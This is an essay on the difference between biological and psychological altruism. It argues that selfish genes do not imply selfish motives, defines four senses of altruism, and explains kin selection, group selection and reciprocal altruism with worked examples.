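# Evolutionary Altruism, Psychological Altruism, and the Confusion of Selfish Genes with Selfish Motives

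## The mistaken inference from selfish genes to selfish people

The word "altruism" means different things in biology and in everyday speech. In biology, an animal behaves altruistically when it lowers its own reproductive success and raises another's. In everyday speech and moral philosophy, people act altruistically when they act out of concern for someone else. A worker honeybee that dies from stinging an intruder is altruistic in the biological sense, whether or not bees have feelings. A father who nurses a sick child may be altruistic only in the everyday sense, because the child's survival adds to his own reproductive success.

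In the 1960s and 1970s biologists worked out how natural selection could favour helping, and in 1976 the zoologist Richard Dawkins gave the new way of thinking a memorable name in the title of his book *The Selfish Gene*. Many people then drew a conclusion about human motives. The reasoning has three steps:

1. Living things have the traits they have because those traits spread the genes that produce them.
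2. Helping others is one of those traits.
3. Therefore anyone who helps is really out for himself.

Biologists accept the first two steps, with some exceptions for traits that arose by accident. The third does not follow from them.

The most quoted expression of this inference comes from the American biologist Michael Ghiselin, who wrote in 1974: "Scratch an 'altruist,' and watch a 'hypocrite' bleed." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* cites the line as an example of a common reading of evolutionary theory. On that reading, altruists would lose the competition for survival to their selfish neighbours and soon die out, so any apparent altruism must be an illusion. But a hypocrite has a hidden motive that differs from the one he professes, so Ghiselin's sentence is about people's minds, while steps 1 and 2 contain no claims about minds.

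### Genes, selection and fitness

A gene is a stretch of DNA that influences how a body, including its brain, develops and works. Parents pass copies of their genes to their offspring. In *Against Nature*, the psychologist Steven Pinker calls genes replicators, meaning things that keep a stable identity through many generations of copying. A "gene for" helping is shorthand. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism*, a gene that "causes" altruism makes its bearer somewhat more likely to behave altruistically, and upbringing and surroundings may still matter a great deal.

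Natural selection happens whenever individuals differ in heritable traits that affect how many offspring they leave. Variants that leave more offspring make up a larger share of the next generation, and over thousands of generations this can build an eye or a taste for sugar without anyone directing it. An organism's fitness is the number of offspring it can expect to have. The actual number also depends on luck, so a strong young animal killed by lightning had high fitness but left no descendants. Fitness is also different from well-being, and a person could have high fitness and a miserable life.

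Helping looks like a problem for this theory. Vervet monkeys give alarm calls when they see a predator, but calling draws the predator's attention to the caller. Suppose that some monkeys in a group inherit a tendency to call and others do not. The silent monkeys benefit from the warnings without taking the risk of calling, so other things being equal they should leave more offspring, and calling should disappear. The most relevant solution here is that a gene can spread through its effects on bodies other than the one it sits in. Pinker gives the example of mammary glands, which take nutrients from a mother's blood to feed her young. The young probably carry copies of the genes for making mammary glands, so those genes become more common when the young survive.

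When Dawkins called genes selfish, he meant that the genes that get copied most are the ones that remain. The primatologist Frans de Waal objects to the word in *Morality and the Social Instincts* (2005) because, in English, selfishness implies an intention to serve oneself, and so some knowledge of what one stands to gain. A vine may profit from smothering a tree, but it has no intentions, so it can be selfish only figuratively. The same is true of genes, which are molecules. De Waal says one often hears that if our genes are selfish, we must be selfish too, but this argument works only if "selfish" means the same thing in both places.

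### What a motive is

A motive is a state of mind that moves someone to act. On the usual philosophical account, desires and beliefs combine to produce further desires, and the chain ends in an action. The encyclopedia gives the example of a person who wants an espresso and believes that the best place to get one is the espresso bar on Main Street. Together, the desire and the belief make her want to go to Main Street. This second desire is instrumental, meaning she has it only because she thinks satisfying it will get her something else she wants. If she learned the bar had closed, she would stop wanting to go there but would still want the espresso.

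Not every desire can be instrumental. If each one depended on a further one, the chain would either run on for ever or go round in a circle, and nothing would get it started. So there must be some desires that people have for the sake of their objects alone. These are final desires. (Philosophers mostly call them "ultimate" desires, a word that biologists use for something else.)

The same distinction applies to wanting good things for other people. The philosopher Philip Kitcher, reviewing a book on altruism in the London Review of Books, describes a lobbyist who works hard to please a politician. The lobbyist wants the politician to be pleased, but only because a pleased politician may do him favours. If the politician's mood had no effect on the vote, the lobbyist would have no desire to please. A friend who wanted the politician to be happy for its own sake would still want that after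 the politician lost the election.

Ghiselin's hypocrite is a person whose kind desires are all like the lobbyist's, each ultimately a means to some benefit for himself. Psychological egoism is the thesis that everybody is like this. A psychological altruist has at least one final desire for another's good.

### A parent at three in the morning

A baby cries in the night, and her father gets out of bed and picks her up. In the distant past, infants whose parents answered their cries were more likely to survive, and they inherited whatever genes made their parents respond, so those genes spread. This explains how the behaviour evolved, but to learn what this father wanted when he got up, we have to find out about him.

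A father who gets up at night to pick up his crying baby may want the baby to stop hurting, and want nothing beyond that. He may instead want quiet so that he can go back to sleep, or fear what his wife would think if he stayed in bed. Only the first motive is a final desire for the child's good. But all three get the baby picked up, and the same ancestral history could lie behind any of them, because selection acts on motives only through what they lead parents to do. A biologist who knows that answering the cry led to more surviving children does not yet know which motive makes parents answer it. Some motives may produce good care more reliably than others, and if so, evolution has some bearing on which ones we should expect to find. But that argument depends on how minds work, and it could support real concern as easily as count against it.

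Suppose the baby is adopted. Her father still gets up, though this spreads none of his genes. If the inference were sound, and parents' hidden aim were to multiply their genes, adoption would be very hard to understand. Pinker lists similar cases in which people use contraception, take vows of celibacy or put off having children for their careers. He concludes that nobody strives to spread their genes, apart from a few oddities such as the fertility doctor who inseminated his patients with his own semen. The doctor's behaviour illustrates what such a motive would look like.

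In Dawkins and Pinker's *Is Science Killing The Soul*, the record of a public debate, Pinker argues that people infer selfish motives from selfish genes because they combine two theories. They have taken from Freud the idea that our real motives are hidden and less respectable than the ones we admit to, so when they hear that genes are selfish, they take the genes to be that hidden self. But the "motives" of genes are a device biologists use to predict which genes will spread, not a person's wishes at any level. Pinker adds that a "selfish" gene sometimes spreads best by building a brain that is not selfish at any level.

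A second mistake, which is easier to miss, is to treat a benefit to someone's genes as a benefit to that person. A father who secretly wanted to multiply his genes as an end in itself would be peculiar, but not obviously selfish. The copies are in his baby's body and will do nothing for his comfort or his bank balance. Losing sleep to care for the baby, for example, can benefit his genes while leaving him worse off.

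But Pinker's reply also has a gap. He shows that parents do not calculate genetic advantage, consciously or otherwise, but this does not show that they want their children's good for its own sake. A father who acts only to escape the misery of hearing his daughter cry is not calculating genetic advantage either. In *Against Nature*, Pinker writes that people have "the goal of pursuing satisfying thoughts and feelings". Taken literally, this is psychological hedonism, the form of egoism on which all we ultimately want is pleasure and the avoidance of pain. It is hard to reconcile with his claim, in the same essay, that genes can build a selfless brain. So egoism may still be true. Hobbes defended a version of it in 1651, long before anyone knew about genes, arguing that the object of every voluntary act is some good to the person who does it. Anyone defending egoism today also has to argue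 from how people's minds work, because evolutionary history does not settle whether egoism is true.

### The error in reverse

People make this mistake in two directions. Some make the one described so far, which in its general form is to conclude that nobody has real concern for others because nature contains no real sacrifice of fitness. Others are sure, perhaps from experience, that people do care about each other, and conclude that selection must have favoured individuals who gave up offspring for the sake of others.

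Parents are a counterexample to both. The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson made the point in *Unto Others* (1998), the book Kitcher was reviewing. Selection might well give a species with complicated minds a final desire for the welfare of its young. Creatures with that desire would be altruists in the everyday sense, but usually not in the biologist's sense, because looking after their offspring raises their own fitness. So real concern can exist without any sacrifice of fitness, and it can arise from the most ordinary kind of selection, in which individuals who leave more descendants replace those who leave fewer. Kitcher noticed that Sober and Wilson argue for parental love in this way, although they had spent the first half of the book defending a much more controversial theory of selection between groups.

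The evolutionary psychologist John Tooby (2012) gives a harsher example in *Genic Selection and Adaptationism*. He observes that, by biologists' definitions, a loving mother who sacrifices herself for her children is acting selfishly. A drug-addicted mother who starves her children and gives all her money to her dealer is an altruist, because she lowers her own fitness and raises that of someone unrelated to her. These definitions are suitable for the theory of selection, but a reader who uses them to judge character will misjudge both women.

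### Kindness as an illusion

The inference matters mostly because people use it to explain kindness away. De Waal calls the resulting view "veneer theory", in which morality is a thin coating over a thoroughly selfish nature. He traces it to a lecture that Thomas Henry Huxley, Darwin's public defender, gave at Oxford in 1893. Huxley compared humanity to a gardener struggling to keep the weeds out, with ethics as the garden and evolution as the source of the weeds. De Waal sees a similar idea at the end of *The Selfish Gene*, where Dawkins tells his readers that they can "rebel against the tyranny of the selfish replicators". De Waal objects that Huxley never explained where the gardener came from. If we are born not caring about anyone else's feelings, it is a mystery why we would want to become model citizens, or how we could.

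De Waal opposes this school and sometimes makes it sound more extreme than his own quotations show. *Morals without God?* (National Humanities Center, 2010) lists the journalist Robert Wright among popularizers who hold that true moral tendencies cannot exist because nature is "one hundred percent selfish". In the passage de Waal quotes in the earlier lecture, Wright makes the milder claim that people often put on a show of selflessness and that selflessness itself is frequently absent. This claim can be tested against how people behave, and there is surely plenty of evidence for it. But that evidence cannot show that selflessness is always absent, and defenders of this stronger view tend to appeal to genes instead.

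They also fall back on self-deception. Most people, if asked, will say that they sometimes care about others for those others' sake, and the reply is that these people must be hiding their true motives from themselves. De Waal notes the irony that anyone who still believes in genuine kindness is then called a wishful thinker, and so counted as another case of self-deception. People do deceive themselves about their motives, and a psychologist might show this in a particular case. But to claim that they must always be doing so, one would already need to know that the real motive is selfish, and the only support offered for that is the three-step argument.

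If egoism were true, nobody would ever act from duty, so on Kant's view no one's conduct would have true moral worth. The only way to get people to treat one another decently would be to give each of them a selfish reason to do so, and anyone designing laws or institutions would have to plan accordingly.

The misreading persists. In October 2026 the historian Nathaniel Comfort marked the fiftieth anniversary of *The Selfish Gene* with an essay in *Nature*. He complained that the book implies that traits such as aggression are hard-wired into people. The biologist Jerry Coyne (2026) replied in *Nathaniel Comfort’s misguided take on The Selish Gene at 50* that Dawkins had said repeatedly that selfish genes need not produce selfish or aggressive individuals, and called the contrary view "one of the most common misunderstandings of the book".

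## The four meanings of altruism

The French philosopher Auguste Comte coined the word "altruism" in the early 1850s, from the Italian *altrui*, meaning "of others". According to an online encyclopedia's entry, *Altruism*, he wanted an opposite to "egoism" that would name all the instincts that make people care about others. The word therefore began as a psychological term. The sociologist Herbert Spencer adopted it, and the psychologist McCullough (2019) points out in *Behavioral Altruism is an Unhelpful Scientific Category* that Spencer used it for a class of behaviours as well as for a kind of motive. Biologists later defined it in terms of offspring, and some moral philosophers use it for moral motivation in general. These four senses call for different kinds of evidence.

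### What each sense measures

Biologists define evolutionary altruism by an act's effects on reproduction. If an act changes the actor's expected lifetime number of offspring by ΔA and the recipient's by ΔR, it is altruistic when ΔA < 0 and ΔR > 0. An act can therefore look like a sacrifice without being altruistic. Clavien and Chapuisat (2012), in *Altruism across disciplines*, give the example of spiders and mantises whose females eat the male during or just after mating. Where food is scarce and a male has little chance of finding a second mate, a male who stays put may leave more offspring than one who tries to escape. If so, letting the female eat him is not altruistic in the evolutionary sense.

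"Lowers" also implies a comparison with some other way of behaving, so nobody can tell whether an individual is an altruist by watching it alone. Sober (1988), in *What Is Evolutionary Altruism?*, imagines an individual that gives one unit of benefit to each of its neighbours. If the others in the population give nothing, this individual is an altruist. If the others give two units, it is selfish, though it does the same thing.

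Behavioural altruism is action that benefits another at some cost to the actor, whatever the motive. The benefit and cost can be of any kind, including money, time and pain. Experimental economists and evolutionary anthropologists use this sense. In many of their studies, people can give money to an anonymous stranger, and the researchers count how much they give. The researchers are often challenging "homo economicus", a model of human beings as caring only about their own pleasure and wealth. Generosity that later benefits the giver would not be evidence against that model, which is probably why Clavien and Chapuisat's definition also requires that the actor have no foreseeable way of getting a compensating benefit.

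Philosophers and psychologists use "altruism" in the psychological sense, to mean action moved by a final desire for another's good. Applying this definition requires finding out why someone acted. Sober observes that if he tries to harm you and helps you by mistake, he is not an altruist. If he gives you a volume of Beethoven sonatas out of the goodness of his heart, he is one, even if you then spend so much time at the piano that you have fewer children. Clavien and Chapuisat's definition is stricter and requires that the act result *only* from motives directed at other people's welfare. It would exclude someone who visits a sick friend for the friend's sake but also because she enjoys being thanked. The looser definition is more useful for deciding whether egoism is true, because a single final desire for another's good refutes egoism even if the person also acts out of vanity.

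The normative sense belongs to moral philosophy and comes in two forms. "Ethical altruism" is the doctrine that the happiness of others should be the main goal of one's actions. The other form describes people. Schramme (2017), in *Empathy and Altruism*, uses "altruism" for the capacity to take the moral point of view and the disposition to act on it, or "the internalized pull of morality". In this sense an act is altruistic when the agent does it for moral reasons, which need not concern anyone's welfare, so keeping a promise to a dead friend could qualify.

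### Preferences and plain helping

Clavien and Chapuisat think that by altruism economists often mean something between behaviour and final desires, which they call preference altruism. They define it as action that results from a preference for improving others' welfare at some cost to oneself, and they credit Kitcher with prompting the idea. Their example is a woman who goes without luxuries and gives the money to charity. If she does this for the warm glow or to improve her chances of entering Paradise, she is still a preference altruist, because she acts on the preference, but she is not a psychological altruist. An economist who wants to predict her donations may never need to know why she has the preference. Anyone asking whether egoism is true does need to know, because an egoist could have the same preference.

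Clavien and Chapuisat describe psychological altruism as a special case of preference altruism. This is nearly right, but by their own definitions only preference altruism requires a cost. A father who takes his daughter to a film for her sake, and enjoys it as much as she does, gives up nothing, so his act is psychological altruism but not preference altruism.

The philosopher Grant Ramsey drops the cost from the behavioural sense as well. In *Can altruism be unified?* (2015), he distinguishes biological and psychological altruism from what he calls helping altruism, which requires only that one individual's behaviour benefits another. He finds this sense in work by de Waal and by the psychologists Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers his case plausible. Warneken, Hare and colleagues (2007), for example, begin *Spontaneous Altruism by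 Chimpanzees and Young Children* with people who act for others "at cost to themselves", and then report that chimpanzees perform "basic forms of helping". Handing over a dropped object counts as helping even if it costs the ape little or nothing.

But these psychologists may mean more than cost-free helping. In *Extrinsic Rewards Undermine Altruistic Tendencies in 20-Month-Olds*, Warneken and Tomasello found that infants who had received a material reward for helping later helped less than infants who had received praise or nothing. They concluded that early helping is intrinsically motivated, which is a claim about the child's mind. Intrinsic motivation is still not enough for psychological altruism, since a toddler may fetch things for no reward because fetching is fun.

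### Six cases

The table applies the four main senses of altruism to six cases. Each case description includes the motives because the last two columns depend on them.

| Case | Evolutionary | Behavioural | Psychological | Normative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A worker bee stings an intruder and dies | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A mother raises six children out of love, without asking whether it is her duty | No | Yes | Yes | No |
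| A volunteer buys contraceptives for women who want them, out of concern for them and because she thinks it right | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A man, out of affection, gives his sick neighbour a remedy that makes her worse | No | No | Yes | No |
| A businessman pays for a hospital ward, purely for the sake of his reputation | No | Yes | No | No |
| A woman drives an elderly neighbour to the clinic, purely because she thinks it her duty | No | Yes | No | Yes |

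A gift can improve someone's welfare while lowering their fitness. The women who receive the contraceptives get what they want but can expect fewer children, so the gift cannot be evolutionary altruism, however much the volunteer gives up.

The businessman is a borderline case. He meets the simple definition of behavioural altruism because his money helps patients and he no longer has it. But Clavien and Chapuisat's extra condition excludes him because he can foresee a return.

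The woman who drives her neighbour to the clinic has a final desire to do her duty. The Stanford Encyclopedia classes this with the desire that great works of art survive: it is a desire neither for one's own good nor for anyone else's. If people have such desires, egoism is false, but that would not make psychological altruism true. (If she did her duty only because she was afraid of hell, she would be an egoist after all.)

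For any two of the four senses, an act can be altruistic in either one without the other, with one exception. Evolutionary altruism is always behavioural altruism too, as long as extra offspring count as a benefit. Counting them as a benefit can seem odd. A man who secretly tampers with a couple's contraceptives raises their fitness, but they would be unlikely to welcome it. Normative altruism without behavioural altruism requires a case in which someone acts from duty but fails to help. All four senses can also apply at once, as when a young man drowns saving a stranger's child because he cares what happens to her and believes he ought to try.

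### Real concern and moral conduct

A psychologically altruistic act can be morally wrong, even though people use "altruistic" as praise. Suppose a teacher marking the entrance examination for a good school raises her own son's mark, and another child loses the place. If she expects nothing in return and wants only her son's happiness, her act is psychologically altruistic, but it is also cheating and unfair to the other child. Parental love is among the most plausible examples of a final desire for someone else's good, and it is also a common source of unfairness.

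A person can also act morally without being psychologically altruistic. The woman who drives her neighbour to the clinic out of duty does the right thing without any final desire for the neighbour's good, and on Kant's view that sense of duty is what gives her conduct moral worth.

Clavien and Chapuisat think psychological altruism has the strongest claim to a link with morality, because common sense and most moral theories judge people by their motives. Evolutionary altruism has a very weak claim, since it occurs in slime moulds. Behavioural altruism also has a weak claim, even among philosophers who judge acts by their consequences. A utilitarian wants the greatest total happiness, and a sacrifice that harms the giver more than it helps others reduces the total. According to the *Altruism* entry, John Stuart Mill made a similar complaint against Comte, that it is a contradiction to seek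 happiness for all through the painful self-sacrifice of each.

In Schramme's usage, the dutiful driver is an altruist and the teacher no longer is. He accepts that many authors reject such a close tie between altruism and moral motivation, but the philosopher Neera Badhwar wrote in 1993 that moral philosophers had typically treated altruism and moral concern as identical for two centuries. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that some will see this as a dispute about words. It does seem to be one, as long as the question of whether people ever want another's good for its own sake is kept separate from the question of whether they ever act because something is right. A "yes" to either would refute egoism, but evidence that people act on principle is not evidence that they care about one another. A writer who uses "altruism" for both can easily present it as if it were.

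### Slides in print

Clavien and Chapuisat collected examples of researchers switching between senses of altruism, several from one circle of experimental economists. In 2003 Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher said they would use a behavioural rather than a psychological definition, but on the same page they wrote that "altruistic motives" lead people to cooperate and punish. A motive cannot be altruistic under their definition, so the reader has to guess what the phrase means.

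Dominique de Quervain, Fehr and their colleagues went further in a 2004 brain-imaging paper on people who pay to punish a cheat. They called the punishment altruistic "in the biological sense" because it typically costs the punisher something and makes the cheat behave better toward others. The cost in such experiments is usually money. The biological sense requires a loss of offspring, and Clavien and Chapuisat point out that money is a poor guide to that, especially in rich societies with low birth rates. So the punishment is behavioural altruism, but it may well not be altruism in any other sense, because most punishers seem to want the satisfaction of revenge.

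The most consequential confusion of meanings in their collection comes from a 2005 book edited by Herbert Gintis and others. It concerns strong reciprocity, a disposition to cooperate and to punish those who do not, even when this is likely to leave one worse off overall. Gintis and his co-authors argue that experiments have revealed widespread "non-self-regarding motives", and that this casts doubt on both the economist's and the biologist's models of human beings. The evidence is relevant to the economist's model, if that model really is "homo economicus", but not to the biologist's, because biological theories of altruism don't claim that people lack concern for others. This is the reverse of the error in the previous section. Three years later Gintis and colleagues wrote that strong reciprocity "must have promoted individual fitness, or it could not have evolved", which, if true, means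 that it is not evolutionary altruism.

Knowing the distinction does not always prevent the confusion. The *Altruism* entry warns against confusing claims about psychology with claims about behaviour. It later reports Dawkins as holding that helping relatives is only apparent altruism, because it spreads the helper's genes, and as concluding that there is "no genuine altruism in nature". On this account, the most we can do is try to teach it to our children. The premise is about genes, but the altruism we would hope to teach children is concern for others, and the word "genuine" makes the shift from genes to motives easy to miss.

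### Whether only the word is shared

One option is to treat "altruism" like "bank", as a single word with unrelated meanings, and take care not to mix them up. In a conference abstract, Ramsey (2013) contrasted this option with a common framework, which his later paper of the same title, *Can Altruism be Unified?*, defends. He accepts that altruism has no essence, but he thinks the concepts fit into a single "altruism space" and that laying them out together could raise new questions about how the space can be filled.

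The evolutionary, behavioural and psychological senses of altruism share a pattern in which one party gains, or is meant to gain, through what another does. They vary in what counts as a gain, whether the actor must lose something, and whether the gain has to happen or only be intended. The normative sense fits this pattern less well, because one can take the moral point of view without trying to benefit anyone. Pfattheicher, Nielsen and Thielmann, in *Prosocial behavior and altruism*, reviewed researchers' definitions and found that almost all of them emphasise promoting the welfare of someone other than the actor, while they differ over motives, costs and social context. But the table shows that promoting welfare cannot be what all the senses have in common. The man with the bad remedy promotes nobody's welfare, though he means to, and evolutionary altruism requires an increase in the recipient's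 fitness, which may do nothing for her welfare.

This pattern probably has historical origins. *What, if anything, is biological altruism?* (2024) argues that the biological concept still keeps a trace of the human, intentional one. Definitions since the 1960s have assumed an actor and a recipient, and the paper questions whether biology has good reason to divide organisms this way. The difficulty appears in Sober's example of an imaginary plant that leaches an insecticide into the soil, protecting itself and everything growing nearby. The plant does not direct the chemical at its neighbours, so calling them "recipients" makes the process sound more like giving than it is.

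So Ramsey seems to be right that the senses of altruism share more than a word. Their resemblance helps to explain why people keep drawing inferences from one sense to another, as nobody does with river banks and savings banks, but it does not support those inferences. Ananth, in *Psychological Altruism vs. Biological Altruism*, argues that the gap between the psychological and biological senses is much narrower than Sober claims, drawing on the psychologist James Mark Baldwin's ideas about how learned and socially transmitted behaviour can influence later evolution. That would be a causal link, however, and a cause and its effect still need separate definitions, as smoking and cancer do.

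Not every position in an altruism space deserves its own theory, either. McCullough calls behavioural altruism a deeply flawed scientific concept, but doesn't object in this way to evolutionary altruism, which picks out a particular route by which natural selection builds complex traits. The "yes" entries in the behavioural column suggest what is wrong with behavioural altruism. They include a bee's sting, a mother's love, a businessman's vanity and a neighbour's sense of duty, and there is little reason to expect one explanation to cover them all.

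## How helping that costs offspring can evolve

An evolutionary altruist, such as a vervet monkey that gives alarm calls, leaves fewer offspring than selfish neighbours that take its help and give nothing back, so altruism ought to die out. Yet sterile worker ants spend their lives raising the queen's young and leave none of their own. The solution biologists found requires altruists to meet one another more often than they would by chance, but not to do better than the selfish animals they meet.

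### Who meets whom

Sober and Wilson illustrate the problem using animals that interact in pairs. An animal that neither gives nor receives help has x offspring. An altruist helps its partner have b more offspring but has c fewer itself, while a selfish animal gives no help. Offspring resemble their parents. The table shows how many offspring the animal in each row has.

| | Partner is an altruist | Partner is selfish |
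|---|---|---|
| **Altruist** | x + b − c | x − c |
| **Selfish** | x + b | x |

A selfish animal has c more offspring than an altruist with the same kind of partner. But if b is greater than c, two altruists do better than two selfish animals. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Let p be the chance that an altruist's partner is an altruist, and q the chance that a selfish animal's partner is an altruist. The average numbers of offspring are then:

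Altruists: p(x + b − c) + (1 − p)(x − c) = x − c + pb

Selfish animals: q(x + b) + (1 − q)x = x + qb

Altruism spreads when the first average is higher than the second. The x cancels, which leaves pb − c > qb, or

p − q > c/b.

If the animals pair up at random, p equals q and the left side is zero, so altruism cannot spread no matter how large the benefit is.

Suppose that x is 10, b is 5 and c is 1, and that 100 of a population of 300 are altruists. Let p be 0.6 and q be 0.2. Sixty of the altruists pair with one another and have 14 offspring each. The other 40 have selfish partners and have 9 offspring each, while those partners have 15. The remaining 160 selfish animals pair with one another and have 10 each. Altruists therefore average 12 offspring and selfish animals 11, and the altruists' share of the population rises from 33 to 35 per cent in the next generation. Their share rises even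 though the altruist in every mixed pair has fewer offspring than its partner, because three-fifths of the altruists receive help and only a fifth of the selfish animals do. With random pairing, a third of each type would receive help, and selfish animals would average exactly 1 more offspring than altruists because they avoid the cost of helping.

The costs and benefits may not simply add together. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on biological altruism, two altruists paired together have 11 offspring each and two selfish animals have 5 each, but in a mixed pair the altruist has none and the selfish animal has 20. The exact condition for altruism to spread is more complicated here, but altruism still dies out if pairing is random and still takes over if like always pairs with like.

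### Helping relatives

Altruists meet one another more often than chance would predict mainly because they live among relatives. In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton showed that a gene for altruism spreads when

r > c/b,

which biologists now call Hamilton's rule. Here r is the coefficient of relationship, the probability that two individuals share a gene because both inherited it from the same ancestor. It is 1/2 for full siblings, 1/4 for half-siblings and 1/8 for first cousins.

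In the simplest case, where each animal carries one copy of the gene and partners are relatives, p − q equals r. With probability r, the partner has the same version of the gene by descent. Otherwise, its version is in effect a random draw from a population in which a fraction f are altruists. So p = r + (1 − r)f and q = (1 − r)f, which gives p − q = r. The animals in the example are paired as if r were 0.4. Since c/b is 1/5 in that example, selection would favour helping a half-sibling (r = 1/4) but not a cousin (r = 1/8). Selection would favour helping a cousin only if b were more than eight times c.

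Biologists call this process kin selection, and field studies support it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, helper birds are much more likely to help relatives raise their young than to help unrelated pairs, and Japanese macaques tend to defend close kin from attack. Ants, bees and wasps have an unusual genetic system in which females share more genes, on average, with their sisters than they would with their own daughters. This may help explain why workers stopped breeding, though biologists disagree about how much it matters.

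Animals do not have to recognize their relatives for this to work. A bird that feeds whatever is in its nest will nearly always be feeding relatives, though cuckoos exploit this habit. Kinship is not strictly necessary either. If a gene for altruism also made its bearers prefer a particular feeding ground, altruists would meet there and benefit one another whether or not they were related. Hamilton pointed out in the 1970s that r should stand for any correlation between the genes of helper and helped. In practice, kinship is still the most important source of that correlation.

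### Selection between groups

Darwin had suggested a different explanation in 1871. A man ready to die for his comrades would often leave no children to inherit his courage, but a tribe with many such men would defeat other tribes. Biologists call this group selection. We can treat each pair in the example as a group of two. A pair of altruists has 28 offspring, a mixed pair has 24 and a selfish pair has 20. Altruists therefore make their groups more productive, even though an altruist in a mixed pair has fewer offspring than its selfish partner.

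Sober shows how the two effects combine in larger groups. In his example, one group of 100 has 99 altruists and one selfish member, and another has one altruist and 99 selfish members. In the first, the altruists have 3 offspring each and the selfish member has 4. In the second, the altruist has 1 and the selfish members have 2 each. The altruists' share falls slightly in the first group and from 1 per cent to half a per cent in the second. But their share of the two groups combined rises from 50 to about 60 per cent, because nearly all the altruists live in the group whose members have more offspring. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

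Altruism does not last if the groups only keep growing. Selfish members keep gaining within each group, a process Dawkins called "subversion from within", and eventually no altruists remain. Sober concludes that groups must also split up and found new ones. If a group of 1,000 that is three-quarters altruist breaks into 50 colonies of 20, some colonies will by chance have a higher proportion of altruists than the parent group had. These can grow and split again, while colonies with too many selfish members die out. Groups must also split before the altruists are gone. If selfish members need fifty generations to take over a group, a group that splits every sixty generations will have no altruists left when it splits.

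In the 1960s the biologists George Williams and John Maynard Smith argued that these conditions would rarely hold, because individuals reproduce much faster than groups do. Most of their colleagues agreed, and kin selection became the standard explanation.

### Favours returned

Kin selection cannot explain help between unrelated animals, including those of different species. The biologist Robert Trivers proposed an explanation for these cases in *The Evolution of Reciprocal Altruism* (1971). Helping can leave an animal with more offspring in the long run if the recipient is likely to return the help later. The two must meet repeatedly, and each must be able to recognise the other and stop helping if the other does not reciprocate.

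Vampire bats are a possible example. A bat that goes without blood for more than a couple of days dies, and on any night some bats fail to feed. Others in the group regurgitate blood for them. The biologist Gerald Wilkinson and his colleagues found that bats tended to share with close associates, and were more likely to share with bats that had recently shared with them. Clear cases in other animals are rare, probably because animals do not often both meet repeatedly and recognize each other as individuals.

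The arithmetic looks like Hamilton's. Suppose that two animals can each help the other every time they meet, at a cost c and with a benefit b, and that after each meeting there is a probability w that they will meet again. Two animals that help each other every time gain (b − c)/(1 − w) each in the long run. A cheat with a helpful partner gains b at the first meeting and nothing after that. Helping is therefore the better policy if w > c/b. In this inequality w measures how likely the same two animals are to meet again, so no correlation between altruists is needed once most animals reciprocate. (A lone reciprocator among cheats would pay c to each new partner and get nothing, so reciprocity needs some other way to get started.)

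But an animal that gains from helping over its lifetime is not lowering its fitness. A bat that shares blood today and is fed in return on a bad night next month will probably leave more offspring than one that never shares. Its sharing is altruistic only if we measure fitness before the favour is returned. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, lifetime fitness is the better measure in theory, though it is very hard to estimate, and by that measure most models of "reciprocal altruism" do not describe altruism.

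Sober reaches the same conclusion by imagining beavers that build a dam together and kill any beaver that tries to use it without having helped. The builders benefit one another, but they also do better than beavers that don't build, so selection between individuals is enough to keep them building. He thinks he is following Trivers, who wrote in 1971 that his model was meant "to take the altruism out of altruism". That phrase is accurate about lifetime fitness but would be wrong about motives, because a bat or a person can help without any thought of a return.

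The return can come from someone other than the recipient of the help. In *Richard Dale Alexander*, a memoir of the American biologist, Strassmann and Queller (2026) credit him with the theory of indirect reciprocity, in which reputation holds a network of cooperators together. People known to be helpful get help from others. Alexander thought that moral systems were systems of indirect reciprocity. If so, much moral behaviour is not evolutionary altruism, for the same reason that the beavers' building is not.

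### When everything that evolves counts as selfish

In the first example, altruists had 12 offspring on average and selfish animals had 11. Sober and Wilson call it the averaging fallacy to conclude from these averages that the altruists were really selfish. A trait has to have the higher average fitness to spread by selection, so calling every such trait selfish makes it impossible by definition for altruism to evolve. No observation of ants or monkeys could count against this definition, which also ignores the fact that the altruist had fewer offspring than its selfish partner in every mixed pair.

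The philosopher Neven Sesardic, in his review *Altruism* (1999), accepts their account of how the argument over group selection changed. At first the critics said that group selection was possible but rare. When researchers began to find apparent cases, the critics redescribed each one as a difference in the success of individuals or genes, which can be done for any case. Sesardic adds that in 1981 Dawkins was willing to use mathematical models to decide whether one of the examples in *The Selfish Gene* involved group selection, but by 1994 he was dismissing groups on principle.

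Sesardic is less convinced that averaging is a fallacy. Sober and Wilson write that nobody has defended it in its general form, but the philosophers Kim Sterelny and Philip Kitcher did so in 1988. Their kind of account need not ignore groups, because it can treat the group a gene is in as part of the gene's environment. This seems a fair defence of the calculation. The averages of 12 and 11 are correct and predict which type will spread, but they do not explain why it spreads or justify calling it selfish.

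Trivers debated this with Sober and Wilson in the magazine *Skeptic*. In *Review of Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson's "Unto Others"*, he wrote that the book used verbal tricks to make group selection look more important than it was. Sober and Wilson replied that he had committed the averaging fallacy. Trivers answered that the loose language was theirs. He said that he and Hamilton had believed they were showing how altruism could evolve, but it now appeared that they had shown life to be "more deeply selfish" than anyone had imagined. He called it "a perverse use of language" to describe a trait as selfish because it benefits its bearer, since nobody calls a man a selfish brute for loving his children. Each side accused the other of the same mistake, and both were right that it is a mistake, though Trivers had encouraged it with his own phrase of 1971.

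### What is still in dispute

Part of the disagreement is about what to compare an animal's fitness with. Suppose an animal does something that gives it 10 extra offspring and gives its partner 20. Wilson calls this weak altruism, because the animal gains fewer offspring than its partner, and he concludes that only selection between groups can favour it. Most of his critics compare the animal with how it would have done without the behaviour. It is 10 offspring better off, so the behaviour will spread even if pairing is random. By the definition used here, the behaviour is not altruism, since it doesn't lower the actor's fitness. The choice of comparison also affects how people classify reciprocity, because a reciprocator never does better than its partner. In 1988 Sober attributed reciprocity to selection between individuals, but he and Wilson later counted it as a special case of group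 selection.

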